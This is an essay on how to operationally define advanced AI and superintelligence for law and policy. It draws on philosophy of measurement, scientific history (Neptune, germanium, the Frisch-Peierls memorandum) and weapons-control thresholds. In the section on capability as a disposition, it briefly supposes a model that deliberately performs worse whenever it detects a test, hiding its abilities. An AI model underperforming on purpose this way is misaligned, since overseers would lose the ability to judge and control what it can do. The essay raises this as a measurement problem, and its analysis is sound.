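# Operational definitions of advanced AI and the problem of referring to capabilities not yet built

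## What an operational definition is and why future AI needs one

An operational definition states a procedure that anyone can use to decide whether a term applies to something. Such definitions matter to AI policy because much of the concern about AI is about systems that didn't exist when people first raised it. A legislator who hears that some future AI may be dangerous has to ask which systems the warning covers. The answer "superintelligent ones" isn't enough, because the legislator would still need a way to tell which systems are superintelligent.

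In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described as unlikely to pass. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted them as banning AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Setting aside a further clause on systems able to disempower humanity, an AI exactly as good as people at most tasks would be banned under "match or exceed" but allowed under "exceeds". Neither wording specifies which people or tasks count, or what test would decide.

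### Bridgman and the measurement of length

The idea of defining a word by a procedure comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard experimenter, reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to keep devising new ones to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces his distrust of unmeasured concepts partly to this experience. In *The logic of modern physics*, Bridgman (1927) held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Newton had described absolute time as flowing without regard to anything external. Bridgman called it meaningless, a harsher verdict than non-existent, because every way of measuring time is relative.

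His main example was length, a name everyone gives to the results of several different procedures. To find the length of a house lot, one lays a rod along it end over end and counts. The same method works for a moving street car if the measurer can jump aboard with the rod, but not if the car is going too fast. For very fast bodies, Einstein used a procedure in which observers with synchronised clocks note where the two ends are at the same instant, then measure the distance between those two places. Motion affects the length found this way but, within experimental error, not the length found by the person on board. Surveyors measure large plots by sighting angles along beams of light, which they assume to travel straight. Astronomers use brightness and spectral type to estimate the distances of remote stars, and physicists find the spacing of atoms in a crystal by solving an equation from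 the wave theory of light.

Bridgman concluded that, strictly, each different set of operations defines a different concept and should have its own name. He allowed two procedures to share a name for convenience if they give the same numbers wherever both can be carried out. He thought concepts were "undefined and meaningless" beyond the range of actual experiment. He granted that people will talk about such regions anyway, but held that they are extrapolating and that only later experiments can justify the extrapolation. By this rule, anyone who describes the AI of the next decade in the vocabulary of this year's tests is extrapolating too.

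It is also unworkable if taken literally. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that it would create endless concepts of length, temperature and everything else, and would defeat the aim of a simple, unified account of nature. By the same rule, a mathematics exam with a calculator and the same exam without one would define two separate abilities, and a new benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) would define a new kind of intelligence. Donald Gillies, another philosopher, objected that if the procedure is all there is to the concept, the procedure can never be wrong. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his famous line was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

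A more modest version survived. Uljana Feest, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds that psychologists who offered operational definitions were giving partial, provisional accounts of how they used a word. This sense suits AI because it lets people choose a procedure whose result they can agree on, while leaving open whether it was the right procedure.

### Construct, proxy and threshold

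Arguments about AI often confuse three things: constructs, proxies and thresholds. A construct is a property that one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. Fever is a construct, in which the body holds its temperature above normal, usually because of an infection. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the construct, such as a thermometer reading. A threshold is the reading at which somebody acts. For example, a nursery might send home any child whose temperature reaches 38 °C.

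Each of these can go wrong by itself. A child who has just drunk hot chocolate may show 38.5 °C without having a fever, which is a fault in the proxy. The choice of 38 rather than 37.7 depends on which mistake the nursery would rather make, so a better thermometer can't improve it. A lower threshold sends more healthy children home, and a higher one keeps more sick children in. The nursery cares about fever only because it cares about contagion, and some contagious children have a normal temperature.

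In AI, the construct might be general intelligence, or the ability to help someone make a pathogen. The proxy might be a score on a set of test questions, and the threshold might be the score at which a developer must add safeguards. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches humans over a wide range of cognitive tasks. Two people who disagree about whether a model has "reached AGI" may be disagreeing about the construct, the proxy, or the threshold, and finding out which saves time.

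### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the gap between proxy and construct early because almost nothing they study can be seen. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the standard treatment of the problem. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct its users take it to measure. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that it comes into question whenever a tester reads a score as a sign of an attribute that has no operational definition and no outside criterion is good enough to establish what the score measures.

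Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This is enough to say that X predicts sweating, but saying that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. An interpretation of a test is justified when the test fits into that network at many points.

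A proxy can become more trustworthy than the rough judgement first used to justify it, as the thermometer did. People began by judging temperature by touch, and a column of mercury had no obvious connection with hotness. But its readings roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by hand-feel. This history offers some encouragement for AI testing.

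Validation needs a shared theory. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, they will draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test measures aggressiveness. The same can happen with any test of "general intelligence" whose users mean different things by the term. Even in psychology, Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed the 1955 recommendations, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Validation is harder still for future AI because nobody can correlate a test score with the behaviour of systems that do not exist, so the part of the network that concerns those systems consists of theory alone.

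### Goodhart's law

A valid measure may not stay valid. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that monetary statistics stopped being reliable guides once central banks adopted them as targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his wording, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern gave the familiar version in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. At the nursery, the pressure comes from parents who have to get to work. They can give a child paracetamol at breakfast, which brings the reading under 38 °C but leaves the child as contagious as before.

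AI is unusually exposed to this because training a deep learning model already means optimising a measure, the cost function, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists other practices that can inflate a finished model's test scores, including training on public data that contains the test items, reporting results selectively, and tuning to the tastes of the people who rate the answers. Gulliksen, a psychologist whom Cronbach and Meehl cite, explained how to judge a similar problem with coaching schoolchildren. If coaching raises both the test score and performance in school, the test still measures intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the score, the test has poor validity. A law or safety policy can instead give developers a reason to want a low score, since a high one may trigger restrictions.

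A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. Write G for the true goal, M for the measure and D for the discrepancy between them, so that M = G + D. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of D, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If we choose the candidate with the highest M from a great many, it probably has a high G as well when huge discrepancies are vanishingly rare, but when they are fairly common, it probably ranks first because of a huge D. The proof distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which increasing M further no longer helps G, from a strong form, in which it harms G.

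Earlier proofs had assumed that G and D are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect where extreme values of both are rare. Where only the discrepancy D has a heavy tail, they constructed a case in which over-optimisation occurs. The most capable future systems are by definition at the extreme, so anyone who proposes a test as a legal trigger should have some idea of how badly its scores can mislead there.

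### What the definition is for

How much of this matters depends on what the definition is for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI and does not pick a correct one. It distinguishes three purposes for defining these terms, which are to build the technology, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. Four specific jobs show more clearly how the requirements for a definition vary with its use.

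A definition that guides research can be loose. A team with a rough idea of "general" ability can revise it after every experiment, and if the idea is bad, the team wastes some work.

A definition used to settle a forecast must be precise, but it can be arbitrary as long as both sides accept it beforehand. If two people bet on whether AGI will arrive by 2030, they need a rule that a referee can apply on the closing date. The usual problem is that the rule is too narrow, so a system passes the listed tests without the ability both people had in mind, or has the ability and fails on a technicality. A late verdict does little harm, because the referee can decide after the fact.

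When a company uses a definition to trigger safeguards, the worst error is triggering them too late, because they are meant to be in place before a dangerous model is in use. A trigger that is too broad costs money and causes delays, which a cautious company can accept. It can also accept some vagueness if a named person has the authority to decide doubtful cases and a duty to decide them early.

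A definition must be most precise when it sets the limits of a criminal offence. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and people who face such a penalty need to know in advance what is prohibited. A definition that is too broad would criminalise ordinary engineering work, and a determined developer could design around one that is too narrow. Courts may also read the words differently from specialists. The Institute for Law & AI notes that judges in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. That meaning can change if, for example, a government adopts a new usage. Common Dreams reported that President Trump announced, the day before the bill appeared, that US government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If that usage caught on, a ban on superintelligence without its own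 definition might seem to cover ordinary AI software such as spam filters.

The review sorts the terms themselves by what they describe:

| Group | What the definition fixes on | Main difficulty for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The kind of mind or system, as in "AGI", "strong AI" or "superintelligence" | People use the terms inconsistently and have no agreed test |
| Pathway | The scientific route, such as scaling up present methods or imitating the brain | Developers may take another route |
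| Societal impact | The change that AI brings about, as in "transformative AI" | The change may be under way before anyone can confirm it |
| Critical capability | A specific ability that could enable extreme harm in some domain | Someone has to foresee which abilities matter, and test for them |

The Institute for Law & AI argues that regulation usually works better when it defines AI by impacts or capabilities rather than form, since a system can do great harm without being fully general or human-like. The argument is persuasive for capabilities, but a definition based on impact is less useful in a law meant to prevent that impact.

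### Criteria for a usable definition

Laws governing older technologies show how a badly chosen proxy can fail. In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers got faster, while the controls grew less effective against adversaries and may have hurt American manufacturers. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, placing them in orbit. The Institute for Law & AI calls such failures governance misspecification, where a legal term meant to stand for the law's purpose fails to match it.

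Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, argues that legal definitions of AI must be neither overinclusive nor underinclusive, and must be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Other writers add that it should be possible to tell whether a model meets the definition before it is deployed, and ideally before it is developed. For systems that do not exist yet, and whose developers will know the rule, these requirements can be reduced to four criteria. A definition should be decidable before harm occurs, be hard to game, cover the systems that pose the risk that prompted it while excluding harmless ones, and still work as the technology changes.

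The nursery's rule does well on the first of these, since taking a temperature at the door takes a minute. It does badly on the second, because paracetamol can lower a sick child's temperature. It tracks contagion only loosely, and it survives a change of thermometer if the new one agrees with the old one where both work, which was Bridgman's condition for keeping the same name. Definitions of future AI also tend to meet some of these criteria better than others. Whether a model will exceed a limit on training computation can be determined before the model exists, but computation is only an indirect measure of danger. "Able to disempower humanity" describes the danger directly, but the only conclusive test is too dangerous to run.

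## How words can refer to machines that do not exist yet

Nobody has yet built a machine able to disempower humanity. A sceptic may therefore doubt that warnings about one mean anything, and can argue as follows:

1. People can test a concern only if they can identify the thing that it is about.
2. They can identify a thing only by having a sample of it or by measuring it.
3. The dangerous AI does not exist, so nobody has a sample of it and nobody can measure it.
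4. Therefore nobody can test the concern, and it has no content.

The last step assumes that a claim nobody can test is meaningless, which is close to Bridgman's view of concepts that go beyond actual experiment. The argument has some appeal because the vocabulary is unsettled. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, holds that "AGI" has no single, stable referent, meaning no one thing that everyone uses the word to pick out, but having several rival definitions is a different problem from having no meaning.

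The first premise is true only if "identify" means being able to recognise the thing when it appears. A town that requires muzzles on dogs over 40 kg has made a rule that covers dogs not yet born. Nobody needs to know in advance which dogs those will be, because they can be weighed. A warning that any machine with certain abilities would be dangerous is general in the same way, and it can be true or false while no machine has those abilities. The sceptic can reply that people in the town are already familiar with dogs, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

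### Samples and descriptions

Some words do depend on samples for their meaning. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that people could talk about water before they knew any chemistry, because they meant whatever had the same underlying nature as the stuff in their lakes and rivers. He imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup, and held that this liquid would not be water.

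If people defined "dangerous AI" by pointing at today's chatbots and saying "more of that", the term would refer to anything with the chatbots' underlying design. It would then include harmless programs with that design and exclude a dangerous machine that worked on other principles.

Other words get their objects from descriptions. Saul Kripke, in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, held that a name acquires its object in something like a baptism, and that later speakers inherit the link from earlier ones. The person giving the name can point at the object or describe it, as when the police use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders.

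David Lewis turned this into a general method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). Suppose a theory T introduces a new term t, and people already understand every other word in it. Replace t throughout with a variable x, which leaves a description of a role. Then t names the one thing that fills the role:

t = the x such that T(x)

Lewis later compared this to a detective who tells the household that X and Y plotted a murder, that X had once worked in a mine, and so on. The listeners learn what "X" means from the story before they know who X is. If nobody fits the story, "X" names nobody, though Lewis allowed that someone who fits it nearly enough may count. A term for a kind of machine can be defined the same way, so that it covers any machine that plays the described role.

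### Neptune, Vulcan and eka-silicon

Astronomers found Neptune from a description. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and sent the position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found the planet that night, less than one degree from that position. The description was good enough to find the planet even though Le Verrier had greatly overestimated its distance from the Sun.

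Others had seen Neptune without knowing what it was. Galileo drew it in 1612 but mistook it for a star. James Challis at Cambridge recorded it twice in August 1846, while searching for it, but didn't recognise it because he lacked an up-to-date star map. In Berlin, a student named Heinrich d'Arrest had suggested using a new map, and he noticed that one of the stars Galle called out was not on it. Challis also had a description of the planet, but only the Berlin observers could quickly check whether a point of light matched it.

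In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same reasoning on Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves forward about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newtonian theory predicts, and he proposed that an unseen planet or belt of asteroids caused this. When a country doctor reported a black dot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier announced a new planet, Vulcan. He calculated that it circled the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours at a distance of 21 million kilometres. Astronomers looked for it at eclipses until 1908 and never confirmed it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without another planet.

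A reader in 1860 could not have told from the wording alone that only Neptune's description matched a real planet. Yet "Vulcan" had a meaning, since astronomers knew what to look for and could eventually conclude that it wasn't there. The irregularity in Mercury's orbit was real, but Le Verrier wrongly attributed it to a planet. Someone who warns of harm from a single superintelligent machine could make a similar mistake if the harm is real but comes from many modest systems acting together.

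Chemistry offers a case where people can check the description item by item. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the properties of an element missing from his periodic table, which he called eka-silicon. Clemens Winkler, a German chemist, was not looking for it in 1886. He had found a constant error of about six per cent in his analyses of a silver mineral, suspected an unknown element, and isolated one that he named germanium. An account from the time, Scientific American's *Germanium*, set the predictions beside the measurements:

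| Property | Eka-silicon, as predicted | Germanium, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | About 72 | 72.32 and 72.28, by two methods |
| Density | 5.5 | 5.469 |
| Density of the oxide | 4.7 | 4.703 |
| Boiling point of the chloride | Near 100 °C, probably lower | 86 °C |
| Reaction with alkalis | Dissolves easily | None with concentrated potassium hydroxide solution, violent with molten |
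| Where it occurs | Minerals containing titanium and niobium | A silver ore |

Mendeleev was wrong about the ore and at best half right about alkalis, but chemists accepted the identification because few other substances could have matched so many of his numbers. In 1904 he described two elements lighter than hydrogen, and neither exists. A good description lets a word refer to something that fits it, but does not guarantee that such a thing exists.

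### A bomb nobody had built

A future AI system is more like an artefact that people described before anyone could make it than like Neptune or germanium, which already existed when people described them. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, told the British government how a uranium bomb would work. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* acknowledges that its conclusions did not rest on direct experiments, "since nobody has ever built a super-bomb yet".

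Frisch and Peierls could describe the atomic bomb before it existed because they had a theory of how it would explode. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases about 2.3 neutrons on average, and each can either split another nucleus or escape through the surface of the metal. A larger sphere has more volume for each unit of surface, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. At the critical radius, the surplus of neutrons from fission equals the loss through the surface. They estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 cm before splitting a nucleus and that the critical radius was 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 cm. A uranium sphere of that size would weigh about 600 grams.

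They also derived a rough formula for the energy E that a larger sphere would release before it blew itself apart:

E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²)(√(r/r₀) − 1)

M is the mass of the sphere, r is its radius, r₀ is the critical radius, and τ is the time the number of neutrons takes to grow about 2.7-fold. At the critical radius the last bracket is zero, so the formula gives no explosive energy. At twice the critical radius, with a mass of 4.7 kg, it gives about a tenth of the energy that fission could release. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a 5 kg bomb would have a yield equivalent to several thousand tons of dynamite.

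The 600-gram figure was far too low. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Mark Chadwick, 2021) gives the critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 as 46 kg, about 77 times as much. The main error was in the fission cross-section, which measures how readily a neutron splits a nucleus. Frisch and Peierls took it to be 10 barns, but the best value today is 1.2. A Paris measurement seems to have misled them because it covered all neutron interactions with natural uranium, not only fission.

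Because the theory showed which quantity mattered, other physicists could find the mistake. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, remembered an American measurement that implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. He suspected that this was too low and began measuring the cross-section at Liverpool. By the summer of 1941 a British committee gave 9 kg as the most likely critical mass and 43 kg as a pessimistic estimate. In 1943 the new Los Alamos laboratory was using an estimate of about 60 kg. Mark Chadwick attributes the accuracy of these early Los Alamos estimates partly to luck, since errors in different constants cancelled out.

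Los Alamos received its first metal spheres of uranium-235 only in October 1944, and the larger ones in April 1945. For most of the project, its physicists were designing a core without enough material to check its critical mass directly. They identified what they were talking about by combining a theory with measurements of other things, such as how neutrons behave in tiny samples. The sceptic's second premise implies that they could not have done so. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) recounts that Peierls had published his formula for the critical mass in 1939 without putting any figures into it, because physicists knew the necessary constants only roughly.

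Frisch and Peierls also wrote that the critical size was the only uncertainty, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would resolve it. So their claim had content in 1940, although nobody could test it yet. This undermines the sceptic's last step as well as the second premise.

Nobody has such a theory for AI. Researchers have found regularities that connect training computation to a model's prediction error, but no formula connects computation, or anything else they can measure, to the point at which a system could overpower its makers. The physicists also had a threshold that exists in nature, since a piece of uranium below the critical mass cannot sustain the chain reaction. A company that chooses a cut-off score on an AI test has no comparable reason to think a model just below it is safe.

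### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known early description of a superintelligent machine does not rely on such a theory. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

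This is a functional definition of the kind Lewis described, and it depends only on what the machine can do. Good guessed that the machine would contain a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters connecting its parts, but a machine without transmitters could still satisfy his definition. A definition by sample would not have allowed him to be wrong about the design in this way.

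His closest equivalent to a critical mass was a remark about cost. He thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no derivation for the factor of two, and no experiment of the time could have corrected it in the way the Liverpool measurements corrected the cross-section.

Good's definition was still clear enough for us to tell that his forecast was wrong. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, and by the end of 2000 nobody had. This was obvious without a precise test because computers were still far below the best humans at most intellectual work. The definition becomes hard to apply only as machines get closer to meeting it. Because it requires a machine to far surpass humans at "all" intellectual activities, a machine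 that only matches them at one does not qualify, and Good did not specify how large a lead counts as "far".

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is also stricter than his argument requires. The intelligence explosion depends on only one activity, the design of machines. A system that surpassed every engineer at designing machines but wrote poor poetry would not be ultraintelligent by his definition, yet it could still set off the explosion. A regulator who adopted Good's wording would have to wait for a machine with more abilities than an intelligence explosion requires.

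### Capability as a disposition

Good defined his machine by what it can do, and philosophers call properties like this dispositions. The standard example is solubility. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

A word like "soluble" is hard to define exactly. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), Rudolf Carnap considered defining a thing as soluble if and only if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. But standard logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false, so this definition makes anything that is never put in water soluble, including a wooden match that has burnt to ash. Carnap instead proposed the weaker rule that *if* someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule no longer makes the match soluble, but it also doesn't determine whether sugar that is never put in water is soluble.

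Many later philosophers preferred to say that the sugar *would* dissolve if someone put it in water. This can be true of a lump that stays dry forever, and people have good reason to believe it because other lumps have dissolved. The lump is already soluble before a test reveals it. In the same way, a model may be able to write a working computer virus before anyone has asked it to.

Testing one AI model gives weaker evidence about the next than testing one lump of sugar gives about another, because the two lumps are the same substance. A new model may differ from the last one in size, training and design, so its developers cannot assume that it will have the same limits. The evidence is weakest for the systems that worry people most, because they are the least like anything already tested.

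Test results also depend on conditions. Sugar stirred into saturated syrup stays solid, so anyone who tested it only there would conclude that it doesn't dissolve. Sugar has to dissolve only once to prove that it is soluble, but a failure proves little until the tester has ruled out bad conditions. The phrase "can far surpass" likewise doesn't specify how much time the machine gets, which tools it can use, or how skilfully someone has to word the question.

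Some things change when they are tested, which can hide the property being tested for. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device that cuts the current whenever anything touches the wire. The wire would be dead whenever it was touched, although it was live until then. A model that performed worse whenever it detected a test would pose the same problem for its developers, who may have to look for hidden abilities in other ways.

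### Open texture

Even a good description with a good test can fail to settle a case that nobody foresaw. In *Verifiability* (1945), Friedrich Waismann imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. People would not know whether to call it a cat, because nothing in their use of the word covers such an animal. He called this "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. More precise rules can make a word less vague, but they cannot cover every situation because nobody can foresee them all.

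The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought legislators could not avoid such cases, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the ones they miss. When a new case arises, an official has to choose whether the rule covers it. Treaty drafters who want to cover future weapons face the same difficulty.

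Such cases are easy to construct for Good's definition. Ten thousand copies of a program working together might surpass the best scientists even if no single copy does. Good expected that, until the first ultraintelligent machine was built, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working very closely together. If such a partnership far surpassed any unaided person, it would be unclear whether the machine had met the definition or had only helped its human partners surpass other people.

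Open texture gives the sceptic little support, because "cat" and "vehicle" also have it and people use both words successfully nearly all the time. But a law about future AI needs someone with the authority to decide new cases, since its wording cannot settle all of them in advance.

### Redefining intelligence

People have often stopped counting an ability as intelligence once a machine had it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess was once a standard example of a task that required thought, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people described its play as mere calculation.

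Some of this is moving the goalposts, but people have also learned that some tests were flawed. They had assumed that anything able to play chess well would have to be clever in other ways, because this is roughly true of humans. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well by searching huge numbers of positions, so chess turned out to be a poor proxy for general intelligence, and it was reasonable to stop using it as one.

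One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the critics stated their objection before the machine succeeded. Good did so for chess, pointing out that a machine might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory". He therefore suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorised openings nearly useless. A win under those rules would have resolved an objection published in advance. Critics who think of a new requirement only after each success give no reason to believe that any result would satisfy them.

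Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence alone will end such arguments about general intelligence, drawing on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's work on "essentially contested concepts" such as art and democracy. To call something art is partly to praise it, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the word. "Intelligence" is somewhat like this. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted.

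### Disagreement about arrival

A description of a future machine can therefore have content, contrary to the sceptic's claim, though the sceptic is right that it is incomplete without a test. Once Galle had found Neptune, other astronomers could check by pointing their telescopes at the same place, but whether a machine counts as AGI depends on which definition people use.

Aguilera Briones used five families of definition, and sources from 2024 and 2025, to check the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but those based on a ladder of capability levels, a psychological test battery or the efficiency of learning new skills did not. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera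 Briones did the scoring alone, so another judge might place some definitions differently.

Two people could accept Good's definition word for word, agree about everything a particular machine has done, and still disagree about whether it is the machine he described.

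## How weapons law defines its objects, including weapons not yet built

No treaty in force uses as a limit any of the figures usually cited as examples of precise weapons thresholds: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235, a payload of 500 kg carried 300 km, and a nuclear test yield of zero. People who think AI is too vague to regulate often contrast it with weapons, which seem concrete. A warhead has a weight and a missile has a range, so diplomats can presumably agree on a number and inspectors can check it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, for example, recommends thresholds of this kind for a ban on AGI.

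### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency uses 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope). Because the 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235, one significant quantity could be about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent or 125 kg enriched to 20 per cent.

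The agency plans inspections using these values and estimates of how long a state would need to turn its material into bomb components. The estimates range from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 1–3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, so the metal needs more frequent checks.

No state breaks the rules merely by having 8 kg of plutonium. A country with a full safeguards agreement may own tonnes of it if it declares the material and keeps it in peaceful use, but it violates the agreement if it diverts 2 kg to a weapons programme.

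The glossary also warns readers not to confuse significant quantities with critical masses. The critical mass of 46 kg for uranium-235 applies to a bare sphere, and a designer can use less by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons back. How much less depends on the designer's skill, so the agency had to make an assumption about skill. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy makes a different assumption and uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already too small, and Moore describes any change as politically charged.

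The line at 20 per cent enrichment is also partly a convention. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 at or above that line and 75 kg below it. A 125 kg stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent is therefore one significant quantity, while the same stock at 19.9 per cent is a third of one, although the two are physically almost identical. The inspectors' figures are administrative lines drawn near a natural threshold, critical mass.

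### 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres

The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 and that now has 35 members. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) explains that the founders took 500 kg as the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km as the shortest useful distance for a strategic strike. Together, the two figures cover any missile that could deliver a country's first atomic bomb, including missiles not yet designed.

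The MTCR's overview, *Missile Technology Control Regime*, puts complete rockets and drones above this line in Category I, where exporters should show the greatest restraint. The MTCR guidelines call for a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, but leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. The regime doesn't stop countries from building their own missiles, as Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have done. But the Arms Control Association credits it with slowing or stopping several programmes, including the Condor II missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together.

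In 1993 the members extended the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. These payloads can be much lighter than a nuclear warhead, so many more missiles could carry them, and the 500 kg figure no longer separated dangerous missiles from the rest. Officials had to judge what a buyer intended, which the Arms Control Association calls a more difficult and subjective task.

The regime also had to decide which machines its range and payload thresholds apply to. Rockets that launch satellites are in Category I because their technology is virtually identical to that of ballistic missiles. Piloted aircraft are exempt, although a fighter jet can carry far more than 500 kg much further than 300 km. Large military drones resemble both missiles and aircraft, and the US government has changed how it treats them even though the thresholds have stayed the same. The Congressional Research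 Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) says that the government decided in 2020 to treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. In September 2025 the government announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of piloted fighters. Reuters (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

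### Zero yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), contains no yield figure and no definition of a nuclear explosion.

The "zero" comes from the negotiations, where the nuclear powers disagreed in 1995 about how large a permitted test could be. The Acronym Institute, which reported on the talks, records that China would not accept an American definition under which zero meant explosive energy equal to four pounds of TNT. France gave up its demand for a threshold on 10 August, and the next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have since affirmed that the ban applies at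 any yield, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*.

They did not agree on a technical meaning for "explosion". According to a US State Department analysis, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, American officials thought a definition unnecessary and probably problematic. The analysis lists activities that may release nuclear energy without counting as explosions, including subcritical experiments, in which fissile material never sustains a chain reaction, and laser fusion, in which lasers ignite a fuel pellet inside a vessel that can contain the energy without damage. In April 2025 the National Ignition Facility in California, which the analysis names as a permitted laboratory, obtained 8.6 megajoules from one pellet. This equals the energy of about four and a half pounds of TNT, slightly more than the "zero"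 that China had refused. The ban therefore depends on the kind of event as well as the energy released.

Negotiators also considered a ban on preparing for a test, but rejected it as unnecessary, too hard to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. A ban on the steps that lead to a dangerous AI system would face the same objections.

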